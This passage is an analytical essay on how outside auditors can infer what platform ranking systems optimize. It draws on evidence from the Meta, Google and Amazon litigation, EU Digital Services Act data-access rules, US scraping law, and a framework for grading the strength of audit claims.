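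Later documents are harder to reconcile with it. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer at a Los Angeles trial showed "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. The lawyer contrasted the company's time-based targets with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent on the app. Zuckerberg replied that time was a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable, and that expecting people to use a valuable product more is different from asking a team to make them use it more.

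A company can forecast that use will rise by 15 percent without rewarding anyone for making it happen. Whether the milestones were forecasts or targets depends on what happened when a team missed one, and the figures alone can't show that.

But the distinction disappears if teams use the proxy to choose between designs. A team told to maximize value, with value measured in minutes, will launch the same features as a team told to maximize minutes. The plaintiff's lawyer made a related point when he asked whether people might also use something more because they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg said this could be true but that he didn't think it applied to Instagram.

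### Sessions or minutes?

According to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*, Instagram's top data scientist testified in a separate trial in Tennessee that the goal was to increase teenagers' "sessions", or visits to the app, rather than their time on it. He admitted that their time on the app had also been rising.

Time spent in an app is the number of sessions multiplied by their average length, so time and sessions usually rise together. If people open the app for four minutes at a time, going from 10 sessions a day to 11.5 raises their daily time from 40 minutes to 46. A company that cared only about sessions could therefore have produced exactly the milestones in the Los Angeles case.

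To tell the goals apart, an auditor needs changes that move sessions and time in opposite directions. Here are four hypothetical changes for a teenager who starts with ten six-minute sessions.

| Change tested | Sessions per day | Minutes per session | Minutes per day | If the goal is time | If the goal is sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More notifications | 11 | 5.8 | 63.8 | Keep | Keep |
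| Better recommendations | 10.5 | 6.2 | 65.1 | Keep | Keep |
| Longer videos | 9.5 | 6.6 | 62.7 | Keep | Drop |
| Gentle reminders to stop | 10.5 | 5.4 | 56.7 | Drop | Keep |

Only the last two changes distinguish the goals, and an outsider sees neither the test results nor most of the changes that Instagram dropped. Sock-puppet accounts can't supply the missing evidence, because researchers decide when those accounts open and leave the app. Volunteers could donate records of their sessions, but without a control group it would be hard to tell which change caused any difference.

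Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, told the Tennessee jury that Instagram shows fewer ads as a session goes on and that the ads become less valuable, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. That gives Instagram a commercial reason to prefer short visits. Suppose ads earn 2 cents a minute for the first five minutes of a session and half a cent a minute after that. Six five-minute sessions would earn 60 cents, while one 30-minute session would earn 22.5 cents. But the 30-minute session would still earn more than the 10 cents from a person who left after five minutes. Falling ad income therefore explains why Instagram might value sessions more than minutes, but not why it would be indifferent to minutes.

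The best reported evidence about an actual launch decision involves "Take a Break", a feature that prompts people to stop scrolling. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that his team wanted it on by default for younger teenagers but did not get approval, because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, explains that he meant the metrics for how long and how often people use Meta's products. His account suggests that Meta still considered time spent in 2022 or 2023, years after Zuckerberg said the company had turned to other metrics. It doesn't show how much weight Meta gave time spent relative to sessions, since the reminder could have reduced both.

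Meta has since made the feature the default in the special accounts it introduced for teenagers in 2024. The company's priorities may have changed. But dozens of states had sued it in 2023, so it may instead have kept the same metrics and accepted a loss on them to reduce its legal risk.

### Competing accounts inside Meta

Lyons testified that Meta's algorithm was "not tuned to maximize time spent" but to "drive value for people". But Thomas Wynter, a senior user experience researcher at the company, had written in a 2023 internal chat that it was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", and that this applied to teenagers as much as to anyone else, according to MLex (2026).

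Both could be right, because a formula like the one for MSI could maximize engagement without maximizing time spent. Lyons's "value" is too vague to test until someone specifies how Instagram measures it.

Neither witness was neutral, since Lyons was testifying for her employer and Wynter described himself as a critic of Meta's legal and communications strategy. In another chat, Wynter had compared a discussion at work to a tobacco company's strategy meeting. When asked about this, he said he had been trying to make his manager feel guilty enough to find him engineers. People often write to colleagues to win an argument, so a vivid private message may not be a careful description of a ranking system.

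Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later returned as a contractor, testified that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, as Ortutay reported in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026). If so, teams had a reason to increase time spent whatever the official goal was. But Béjar last worked at Meta in 2021, so he had no first-hand experience of the period the milestones cover.

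Records of experiments would be better evidence than any of this testimony. Tomas Kabbabe, Instagram's senior director of data science and probably the witness who spoke of sessions, told the jury that the company can't decide what to launch "purely by intuition" and has to test, according to MLex (2026). Instagram should therefore have records of tests in which sessions rose and time fell, or the reverse, and of what it did next. A few dozen such cases could do more to settle the dispute than all the emails about goals.

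### How the cases against Meta ended

The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable in March 2026 for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, and the judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta in August to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, which brought the company's total there to $942 million (Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)).

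Meta settled the largest case on August 26, before a judgment, when four states leading a coalition of 29 were in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The Tennessee case was also settled, as Hall reported in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* (2026).

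Meta denied the states' allegations, and neither the settlements nor the Los Angeles verdict established what Instagram's ranking maximized. The verdict concerned harm, which a product can cause whichever metric its designers used. Thousands of other cases continue. Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta must now offer young users a feed without personalization and give an independent auditor "expansive access" to information. The unpersonalized feed could give outside researchers a baseline for measuring what Instagram's ranking amplifies.

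### Google and clicks

Website owners suspected for years that Google moved a page up its search results when people clicked on it. In 2014 Rand Fishkin, a search marketing expert, asked his Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click on his page. A couple of hundred people did, and within hours the page rose from seventh place to first. His request may also have attracted links and other attention, so the test did not isolate the effect of clicks. When another marketer, Bartosz Góralewicz, used bots to generate clicks, he saw no effect. Google might have been ignoring all clicks, or only those that looked automated.

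Google's public statements went against Fishkin's theory. In 2019 Gary Illyes, an analyst on its search team, dismissed ideas about click-through rates and time spent on a page as "made up crap". But contrary evidence had been public since 2015, when the Wall Street Journal obtained part of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report. In it, Udi Manber, a former head of search quality at Google, said that click data affected the ranking. He explained that if most people chose the second result over the first, Google would eventually switch them.

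The US government's antitrust case against Google removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the company uses clicks to rank search results. In 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified about Navboost, a system that helps rank results using 13 months of users' clicks. He called it one of Google's important signals. In May 2024, leaked documentation for an internal Google system listed quantities such as "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks". The last apparently refers to the result a searcher finally settled on. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or out of context.

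So the outsiders were right that clicks matter, and Illyes's dismissal was misleading at best. The testimony is stronger evidence than the leak because Nayak was describing a working system. The leaked documentation listed more than 14,000 attributes, but not how much each one counted or whether Google still used it.

Google's use of click data doesn't show that clicks are its objective. A search engine designed only to give people the most useful page would still use data on which pages they chose and which they quickly abandoned. One designed to maximize clicks would use the same data, but it would also favor pages with misleading titles that people click on and regret. Google's distinction between good and bad clicks suggests that it was trying to separate useful pages from misleading ones. It also uses scores from human raters to evaluate changes to search.

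### Amazon's own brands

Evidence about Amazon's search results came from outside and inside the company at almost the same time. In October 2021 the Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, published an analysis of 3,492 popular searches on Amazon's American site. Amazon's own brands, and brands sold only on Amazon, made up 5.8 percent of the products in the sample but took first place 19.5 percent of the time. Membership in this group alone predicted whether Amazon had put a product first in about seven cases out of ten, better than star ratings or numbers of reviews did.

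Like other feature tests of Amazon's rankings, this one could not account for sales, which might have justified the positions. Amazon's own defense was that many of these listings, labeled "featured from our brands", were merchandising placements rather than search results. If so, the ranking formula could be neutral even though the page as a whole was not, because a separate rule filled the top place.

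A day before the Markup's article appeared, Reuters reported on internal documents from Amazon's private-brand business in India. One of them, a 2016 report, described "search seeding", which the business used to put newly launched products among the first two or three search results. Amazon called Reuters' claims factually incorrect and unsubstantiated, and said it ranked products by relevance, regardless of who owned the brand.

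The documents describe a mechanism and state its purpose, which the Markup's statistics could not do. But they concern India in 2016, and the Markup studied the United States in 2021, so they make favoritism a more plausible explanation of the American figures without establishing it. A retailer might also seed new products because they have no sales history for the algorithm to use. That explanation would be more plausible if independent sellers' new products got the same help.

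In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people who had worked on the project, that Amazon's lawyers had objected to putting profit directly into the search algorithm, so engineers added variables that tracked profit instead. According to the report, they then checked proposed changes partly by whether they made search more profitable. Amazon denied that it had changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. If the report is right, profit influenced the ranking without appearing by name in the code.

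In its 2023 lawsuit, the FTC alleged that Amazon called irrelevant ads in its search results "defects", and that its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because the extra advertising revenue outweighed the harm to shoppers. That would be direct evidence of a trade-off between the company's interests and its customers'. However, it concerns paid placements and offers little evidence of whether the unpaid ranking favored Amazon's brands.

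### Project Nessie

The same lawsuit disclosed a pricing program that outside researchers appear to have missed. The FTC alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict which products' prices other online stores would raise if Amazon did, then raised its own prices for those products and kept them high once its rivals had followed. The Wall Street Journal reported that the algorithm returned a price to its earlier level if rivals did not follow. The FTC puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion and says that Amazon paused the program during busy, closely watched shopping periods before stopping it in 2019.

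Amazon says the FTC has grossly mischaracterized the program. According to Amazon, Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and the company scrapped it because it did not work as intended. The judge set a trial for February 2027.

No study published before the lawsuit seems to have identified this pattern. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* came close. It used hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large online retailers in 2018 and 2019, when Nessie was allegedly still running. It found that retailers with faster pricing technology responded quickly to price changes by slower rivals, and its model showed how this could raise prices without any agreement. But it studied fast retailers following slower ones, while Nessie, as the FTC describes it, involved Amazon moving first.

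An auditor who suspected such a program could have tested for it with public prices, by looking for increases that Amazon made first and checking whether they lasted only when rivals matched them. That would not be enough, because a retailer that was simply experimenting would also reverse increases that lost it sales. The pauses would have been stronger evidence. If Amazon led fewer increases on undiscounted products during its Prime Day sale and resumed afterwards, neither costs nor ordinary experiments would explain the timing well.

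The two accounts of Nessie's purpose also imply different starting prices. If Amazon is right, the increases should have followed rounds of price cuts that had left a product unusually cheap, whereas if the FTC is right, many should have started from ordinary prices, on products where rivals reliably followed Amazon's increases. Outsiders might still be able to use old price records to tell which account is right, but they had no reason to make this particular comparison before the lawsuit.

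### How far can disclosed documents settle an objective?

Lawyers select the documents that emerge in a lawsuit, so they are not a random sample. Suppose that 30 percent of planning documents name time as a goal at a company where time is the main objective, and 3 percent do at a company where it is one minor concern among many. A randomly chosen document is ten times as likely to name time at the first company. But if a lawyer reads 100 documents and shows the jury the most damaging one, she will almost certainly find one that names time at the first company and has a 95 percent chance of finding one at the second, so the jury can infer almost nothing from that exhibit about which kind of company produced it.

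The opposing side can correct some of this by showing its own documents. In Oakland, The Next Web reports, the states cited an internal survey in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using Meta's apps, and Meta cited the 41 percent in the same survey who felt positive. Jurors learned more from hearing both figures than they would have from either alone. But a company may not want to publish its launch records, even when they would help its defense, because competitors would read them.

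The absence of an incriminating document is weak evidence that nobody wrote one, because some documents never reach the court. Companies may withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, and the Oakland judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling that privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. For years, Google let employees' internal chats be deleted automatically while it had a duty to preserve evidence.

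Even a complete and honest document may describe the wrong one of the four things people call a system's objective. The 2016 email about teenagers' time states a business goal. To learn whether that goal shaped the feed, an investigator would have to trace it to the metrics teams used, then to the changes they launched, and then to the weights. The MSI documents allow most of this tracing for Facebook. The exhibits reported from the Instagram trials include goals, projections and a rejected feature, but no ranking weights.

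Internal documents can also be out of date. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), when a lawyer asked Zuckerberg about goals for increasing the time ten-year-olds spent on Instagram, he told the Los Angeles court that he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. Instagram has run many thousands of experiments on its feed since that email was written. An auditor can still treat the goal in an old document as a candidate objective and test whether today's feed optimizes for it.

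## What data and methods does the law open to outside auditors?

An auditor who wants to know what a feed optimizes today needs more recent data than lawsuits usually reveal. European Union law lets researchers request this data from the largest platforms. American law gives them no such general right, and matters mainly because it determines what a platform can do to people who collect data without permission.

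### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that reach more than 45 million people a month in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Those designated include social networks and marketplaces such as Temu and Zalando. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company's duties start four months after designation, so ChatGPT's begin in December 2026.

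Article 40 lets researchers request public data under one paragraph and non-public data under another. The conditions below come mostly from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Who can apply | Anyone independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | Members of a research organization who are independent of commercial interests |
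| What they can get | Whatever the platform's site or app shows publicly, in real time where possible | Data the platform holds internally |
| Permitted purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, or judging what platforms do about those risks |
| Other conditions | Disclose funding, keep the data secure, request only what the research needs | The same, and publish the results free of charge |

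The regulator in the right-hand column is the digital services coordinator of the country where the platform has its European base. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but that office makes only an initial assessment.

In July 2025, the Commission adopted a delegated act with detailed rules for access to non-public data. A coordinator normally has 80 working days to decide on a researcher's application. If it approves, it sends the platform a request that specifies the data and how the researcher will access them, for example in a secure computing environment that the data never leave. The platform can ask for changes, but commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal and may justify only stricter safeguards.

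The preamble to the delegated act gives examples of what researchers may request, including the data a platform uses to personalize recommendations, the prices and quantities of goods, and the results of A/B tests. Test results could be the most valuable of these for inferring an objective. After each test, a company's two main options are to launch the change or drop it, so the results would largely remove the problem of the unknown choice set.

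Suppose a platform launched 32 of the 40 changes that raised visits and reduced time spent in tests, but only ten of the 40 that did the reverse. Visits would then seem to matter more than time in its decisions, at least for trade-offs of the size it had tested. With more tests, an auditor could fit the kind of logit model economists use for product rankings and estimate how many minutes the company would give up for one more visit. The auditor would still have to ask whether the company had dropped some changes for legal reasons, or before recording any result.

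### Would a study of an objective qualify?

The Act's list of systemic risks includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. A system's objective is not on the list, so an applicant would have to explain how the objective contributes to a listed risk. An application to study what Instagram maximizes would probably fail, but one to study whether Instagram rejects features that protect teenagers' sleep because they reduce visits would have a much better chance.

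The Commission has read "systemic risk" broadly. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyzes the Commission's December 2025 decision against X. X had turned down researchers because they studied how people misused the platform instead of its "structural and operational systems characteristics", and the Commission found this definition of systemic risk too narrow. A study of what a feed's ranking maximizes would have met even X's definition, as long as it concerned a risk in the EU. But the decision was about public data, and national coordinators will set their own precedents for non-public data.

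Applicants must also show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate. This is easier when auditors are testing specific candidate objectives than when they are searching for an unknown one, because they can specify which records would distinguish the candidates.

Self-preferencing is harder to fit under Article 40. The rights on the Act's list include a high level of consumer protection, so a study of whether Amazon steers shoppers toward worse or more expensive products might qualify. Researchers would have good reason to request sales figures by rank, which outside studies of Amazon's search results have lacked. Harm to rival sellers is a competition matter, which the EU handles under the Digital Markets Act, a law with no equivalent of Article 40. No coordinator appears to have ruled on an application to study either kind of harm.

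### No known approvals

*If at first you don't succeed* describes an application that Goanta and Iamnitchi's team filed on October 28, 2025, the day the online portal opened. The team wanted data on how TikTok creators made money from political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish coordinator refused the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven legal criteria. The team had not proved that its members were eligible researchers. It had also said too little about its independence from commercial interests, its data security, why it needed the data and the periods it had asked for, and how it would publish results without exposing personal data.

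Some of the reasons for the refusal concerned paperwork. The team, from two Dutch universities, had sent proof of their status in a language that the Irish authority does not accept. They do not list the purpose of the research among the reasons, which is mild evidence that the systemic-risk test is easier to pass than the other requirements. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

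Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access by then. That was still true in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Nobody seems to have announced an approval since.

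Applicants also have to know what to ask for. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns says these remain "highly superficial". The American trials of Meta may help, because witnesses named particular metrics and tests. For example, a European researcher could now ask for the results of Instagram's test of "Take a Break".

### Public data and the fine on X

Most platforms meet their duty to share public data through a research API, an interface that answers queries from a researcher's software, but they apply the rules very differently. According to the academic blog Snurblog, researchers' reports suggest that X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Marsh and Seiling write that X approved no applications in the first five months of the rule, and that three part-time employees handled the applications.

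In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for how it treated researchers. The Commission decided that X could not charge eligible researchers for public data, reject them because they lived outside the EU or had no institution, or use its terms of service to forbid them from scraping (automatically collecting) public data from the site. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, although the board of national coordinators had considered it insufficient, according to the Commission's own *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit of the changes.

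Scraping is especially useful for studying what a feed optimizes because it can record the order in which the feed shows posts. But *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) points out that X has promised only to remove its contractual ban, so it could still block scrapers by technical means. It is also uncertain whether the protection for scraping covers sock-puppet accounts, because the Act does not define "publicly accessible" and a personalized feed is visible to only one account even if every post in it is public.

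In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Meta has since avoided a fine in a separate part of its case by promising to make it easier for users to report illegal posts, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

### What research interfaces leave out

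Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked how much of a real feed researchers can retrieve through platforms' research APIs. They ran one sock-puppet account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts in all, then looked for those posts in the APIs.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
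|---|---|---|
| Share of recommended posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields in the research API, out of those the platform sends to a user's browser | 32 of 186 | 100 of 236 |

The 50 percent figure for Instagram is out of date because it reflects a rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the limit to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5 percent of the same posts. On TikTok, between 18 and 23 percent of the posts had been deleted or made private within weeks, which may explain most of the missing quarter.

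Even so, the missing posts can distort an audit. At the last check, 54 percent of the political posts were still online, compared with 79 percent of the others. If 30 percent of a feed had been political, an auditor who reconstructed it from the surviving posts would find only 22 percent. If 25 percent of a chronological baseline recorded at the time had been political, the auditor would conclude that the platform had demoted politics when it had amplified it.

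The missing data fields probably matter more for inferring an objective. Judging by their names, some record whether the platform has attached a warning to a post or reduced its distribution. With that information, an auditor could tell whether a post ranked low because of a moderation decision or the ranking weights. Neither research API supplies these fields. The companies don't document them, so Bekavac and Mayer had to guess what they mean.

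Research APIs also provide posts and engagement counts, but not what the ranking chose for a particular person. An auditor can still use them to estimate part of the set of posts the ranking could choose from. Pecher and colleagues could not tell whether TikTok showed their accounts so few climate videos because few were available. Comparing a count of recent climate videos from the API with what the accounts saw would help answer that. The engagement counts are less useful because TikTok's can be up to ten days out of date, while its ranking presumably uses current ones.

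### Mandatory audits

Every designated platform must pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance with the Act. The platform must give the auditors all relevant data, so they have far better access than researchers. But they check legal duties, and no duty specifies what a feed may maximize. The closest duty requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance. An auditor could compare that statement with the actual ranking weights and test results.

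Auditors have mostly done less than this, largely confining themselves to procedural checks, according to Bekavac and Palmieri, who also write that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the 2026 reports do not address whether platforms keep people safe. Some auditors do contradict their clients. For example, FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Anyone can see whether a site checks ages, but auditing a ranking objective would require measurements that only the platform can supply.

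The Commission can demand that platforms explain their algorithms, but outside researchers see only what the Commission chooses to publish. It can also act on what it learns, as when it told TikTok in November 2026 to change its feed (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)).

### Asking for one's own data

People have a right to a copy of their own data from companies of every size, and they don't need a regulator's approval to use it. The studies of Uber drivers' pay and TikTok users' viewing histories relied on this right. It also covers Uber's ride service, which Article 40 does not cover because the EU's highest court classified the service in 2017 as a transport service and not merely an online intermediary.

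When a company makes a fully automated decision that significantly affects someone, that person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam held that Uber had to explain to drivers how it used their data to set prices and assign trips, and that it could not refuse simply by claiming trade secrets.

In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court described what such an explanation must contain. Companies must describe the procedure and principles they applied. They do not have to hand over the algorithm, and a formula alone would not be enough. One acceptable way to explain a result is to say how much different personal data would have changed it. An Uber driver, for example, might learn how much her pay offer would have risen if she had rejected more trips. The answer would reveal part of Uber's policy, but several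 objectives could still explain it.

It is less clear whether people can demand similar explanations of a feed. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that choosing what to show someone could count as such a decision, notably when the consequences are serious. Gig workers have a stronger claim under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which governments had to write into national law by December 2, 2026. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use and the relative importance of each.

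A request for personal data covers only the person who makes it, so one driver cannot use it to find out what Uber offered another for the same trip. This is why groups such as Worker Info Exchange pool many drivers' records.

### Britain's unused potential

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows British ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety, but it does not itself open any data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that a publicly funded taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), whose author led the writing of the taskforce's report, notes that X withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta shut CrowdTangle,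 a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Even if ministers use the new power fully, it would be of little help to anyone studying prices or product rankings, because it is limited to online safety.

Ofcom, the British regulator, has more power. In October 2026 TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge to its demands for large amounts of data on how they moderate harmful content (Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*). The companies must give the data to Ofcom, but this does not entitle researchers to see them.

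### Test accounts and scraping in the United States

American researchers often collect data themselves, but platforms' terms of service usually forbid fake accounts and scraping. Researchers who break those terms might in principle be prosecuted or sued for breach of contract. Even if a court rules out prosecution, the platform could still sue.

The criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination using invented applicants and vacancies asked a court to declare that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In March 2020, a federal trial judge in Washington held that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The researchers' plans were therefore not criminal under it, so he dismissed the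 case as moot without deciding the constitutional question.

*Sandvig* is one trial court's interpretation of one statute, and other courts need not follow it. It did not establish a right to run test accounts, although researchers sometimes cite it for that, and it does not stop a company from closing an account or suing over its terms.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. This makes it much harder to prosecute an auditor for what she does with an ordinary account. But the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits without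 a technical barrier. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites is not enough by itself to justify charges. The department can change that policy, and it does not bind private companies.

The contract risk is more serious. When LinkedIn tried to stop a company called hiQ from scraping public profiles, a federal appeals court concluded in 2022 that the scraping probably did not violate the anti-hacking law. Later that year, a trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors who created fake accounts.

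X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, after the nonprofit published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the nonprofit had scraped posts in breach of the terms and obtained other data using someone else's login. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had asked to recover the money it lost when advertisers left after reading the reports, and the judge would not allow that through a contract claim. He did not rule that researchers may scrape, and a platform that sued only for the cost of handling the scraping might have a better chance. X appealed the dismissal.

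A platform can also stop an audit without suing. The Ad Observatory at New York University, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, collected political advertisements from volunteers through a browser extension. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. Facebook cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the order did not bar the company from making exceptions for good-faith research. For an auditor running a few dozen test accounts, losing them mid-study is probably a greater risk than being sued.

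The table compares what each source of data could contribute to inferring an objective.

| Source | What the system showed | Choice set | Predictions and weights | Test results and launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts and scraping | Yes, for invented users | Partly, if there is a chronological feed | No | No |
| Requests for one's own data | Yes, for people who ask | No | Sometimes, as an explanation | No |
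| Research APIs under Article 40(12) | Posts, but not who saw them | Partly | No | No |
| Non-public data under Article 40(4) | Researchers can ask | Researchers can ask | Researchers can ask | Researchers can ask, but no known approvals |
| Annual audits under the Digital Services Act | Auditors can see it | Auditors can see it | Auditors can see them | Auditors can see relevant ones, but reports focus on compliance |
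| British researcher access | Depends on regulations | Depends on regulations | Depends on regulations | Depends on regulations |
| Documents from lawsuits | Rarely | Rarely | Occasionally | Occasionally, as lawyers select them |

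## How strong a claim can an outside auditor defend?

An auditor who has only test accounts can defend a claim about what a feed showed those accounts, but not one about what the company wanted. Several other claims fall between these two, and the table orders them from weakest to strongest, with examples about Tern, the invented video service.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed | Wording that does not overreach |
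|---|---|---|---|
| The system did this | Dated records, a described sample and a measured error rate for labels | Test accounts, scraping or donated data | "In February, 8 percent of the videos Tern showed our 40 accounts were about dieting." |
| It responds to this signal | A change in one signal, with identical control accounts | Accounts the auditor controls | "For accounts like ours, watching dieting videos to the end raised their share of the feed from 8 to 31 percent." |
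| Its behavior conflicts with its stated objective | A statement precise enough to predict behavior, and results that it makes improbable | The same, plus a measure of what the company says it pursues | "If Tern ranked purely by satisfaction, we would see this result about once in 60,000 tries, assuming our survey is as accurate as we estimate." |
| One candidate objective fits better than another | Cases in which the candidates predict different behavior | Measures of both quantities for the same items | "Expected minutes fit these 50 pairs better than satisfaction does, but a blend may fit better still." |
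| This is the objective | Ranking weights, and records of which changes the company launched | Internal data | "In February, Tern's formula combined minutes with viewers' opinions, and Tern judged changes to it by days of use." |
| The company intended it | Evidence of what the people who decided knew and chose | Documents or testimony | "The team kept the February change knowing that it had reduced watch time." |

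An auditor who counts what 40 accounts saw can draw conclusions about teenagers only if the accounts behave like teenagers, which auditors can seldom show. Whether she can show that a company contradicts its stated objective depends on how specific the company has been. The Instagram executive's claim that its algorithm was tuned to "drive value for people" is too vague for any ranking to contradict. A company that has stated a precise objective can still reply that it pursues that objective but predicts it badly. The auditor should therefore report how bad the predictions would have to be to produce her results.

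The claim about intent comes last because it asserts the most about the company, but an investigator can sometimes prove intent without knowing what the system optimizes. The documents Reuters described from Amazon's private-brand business in India, if accurate, show a plan to raise new products in search results, but they don't show what else affected the ranking.

### What each level of access permits

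Sharma and colleagues divide audit questions into three kinds. Take a woman whose feed is full of videos about sadness.

| Kind of question | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do people who like sad videos see fewer videos about other subjects? | Records of what the feed showed and how people reacted |
| Interventional | What will the feed show her if she rejects sad videos from now on? | Accounts whose reactions the auditor controls |
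| Counterfactual | What would it show her today if she had rejected them last month and nothing else had differed? | The ability to retrain the system on an edited history |

Normally only the platform can determine what a user's feed would have shown if she had behaved differently, which matters when people argue about who is to blame for a narrow feed. If rejecting certain videos last month would have cleared them from her feed, then by Sharma and colleagues' reasoning, her narrow feed does not show that she lacked control over it.

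For interventional questions, they propose a measure called reachability. It is the highest probability of seeing item j that a user can bring about by changing her next k reactions:

max over f₁, …, f_k of E[P(A_{t+k} = j | do(O_t = f₁(A_t)), …, do(O_{t+k−1} = f_k(A_{t+k−1})))].

A is what the feed recommends at each step, O is the user's reaction, and each f is a rule for reacting. "Do" means the auditor sets the reaction instead of observing it, and E averages over the recommendations the feed might make along the way.

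Suppose 1 percent of the woman's videos are about gardening. If she taps "not interested" on the next 20 sad videos, the share rises to 3 percent. If she watches every gardening video to the end and skips the rest, it rises to 30 percent. Reachability is based on the most effective reaction, so it is at least 30 percent. The platform could cite that figure as proof that people control their feeds, and a regulator could cite the 3 percent as proof that they don't. Both figures would be correct for the reaction tested, but the regulator's is better evidence of what happens to people who trust the button.

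An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how a small change in someone's reactions would alter the recommendations, though even full access would not reveal the launch metric. With black-box access, she has to try changes and compare the results. Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches on a public set of a million film ratings. The black-box search found less effective reactions than the calculation, but it measured equally well how far one user could disturb another's recommendations. A real auditor should expect to do worse, because the simulated auditor could query the system freely, while an account on a live feed gets only one sequence of videos.

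### Meta's emergency changes in 2020

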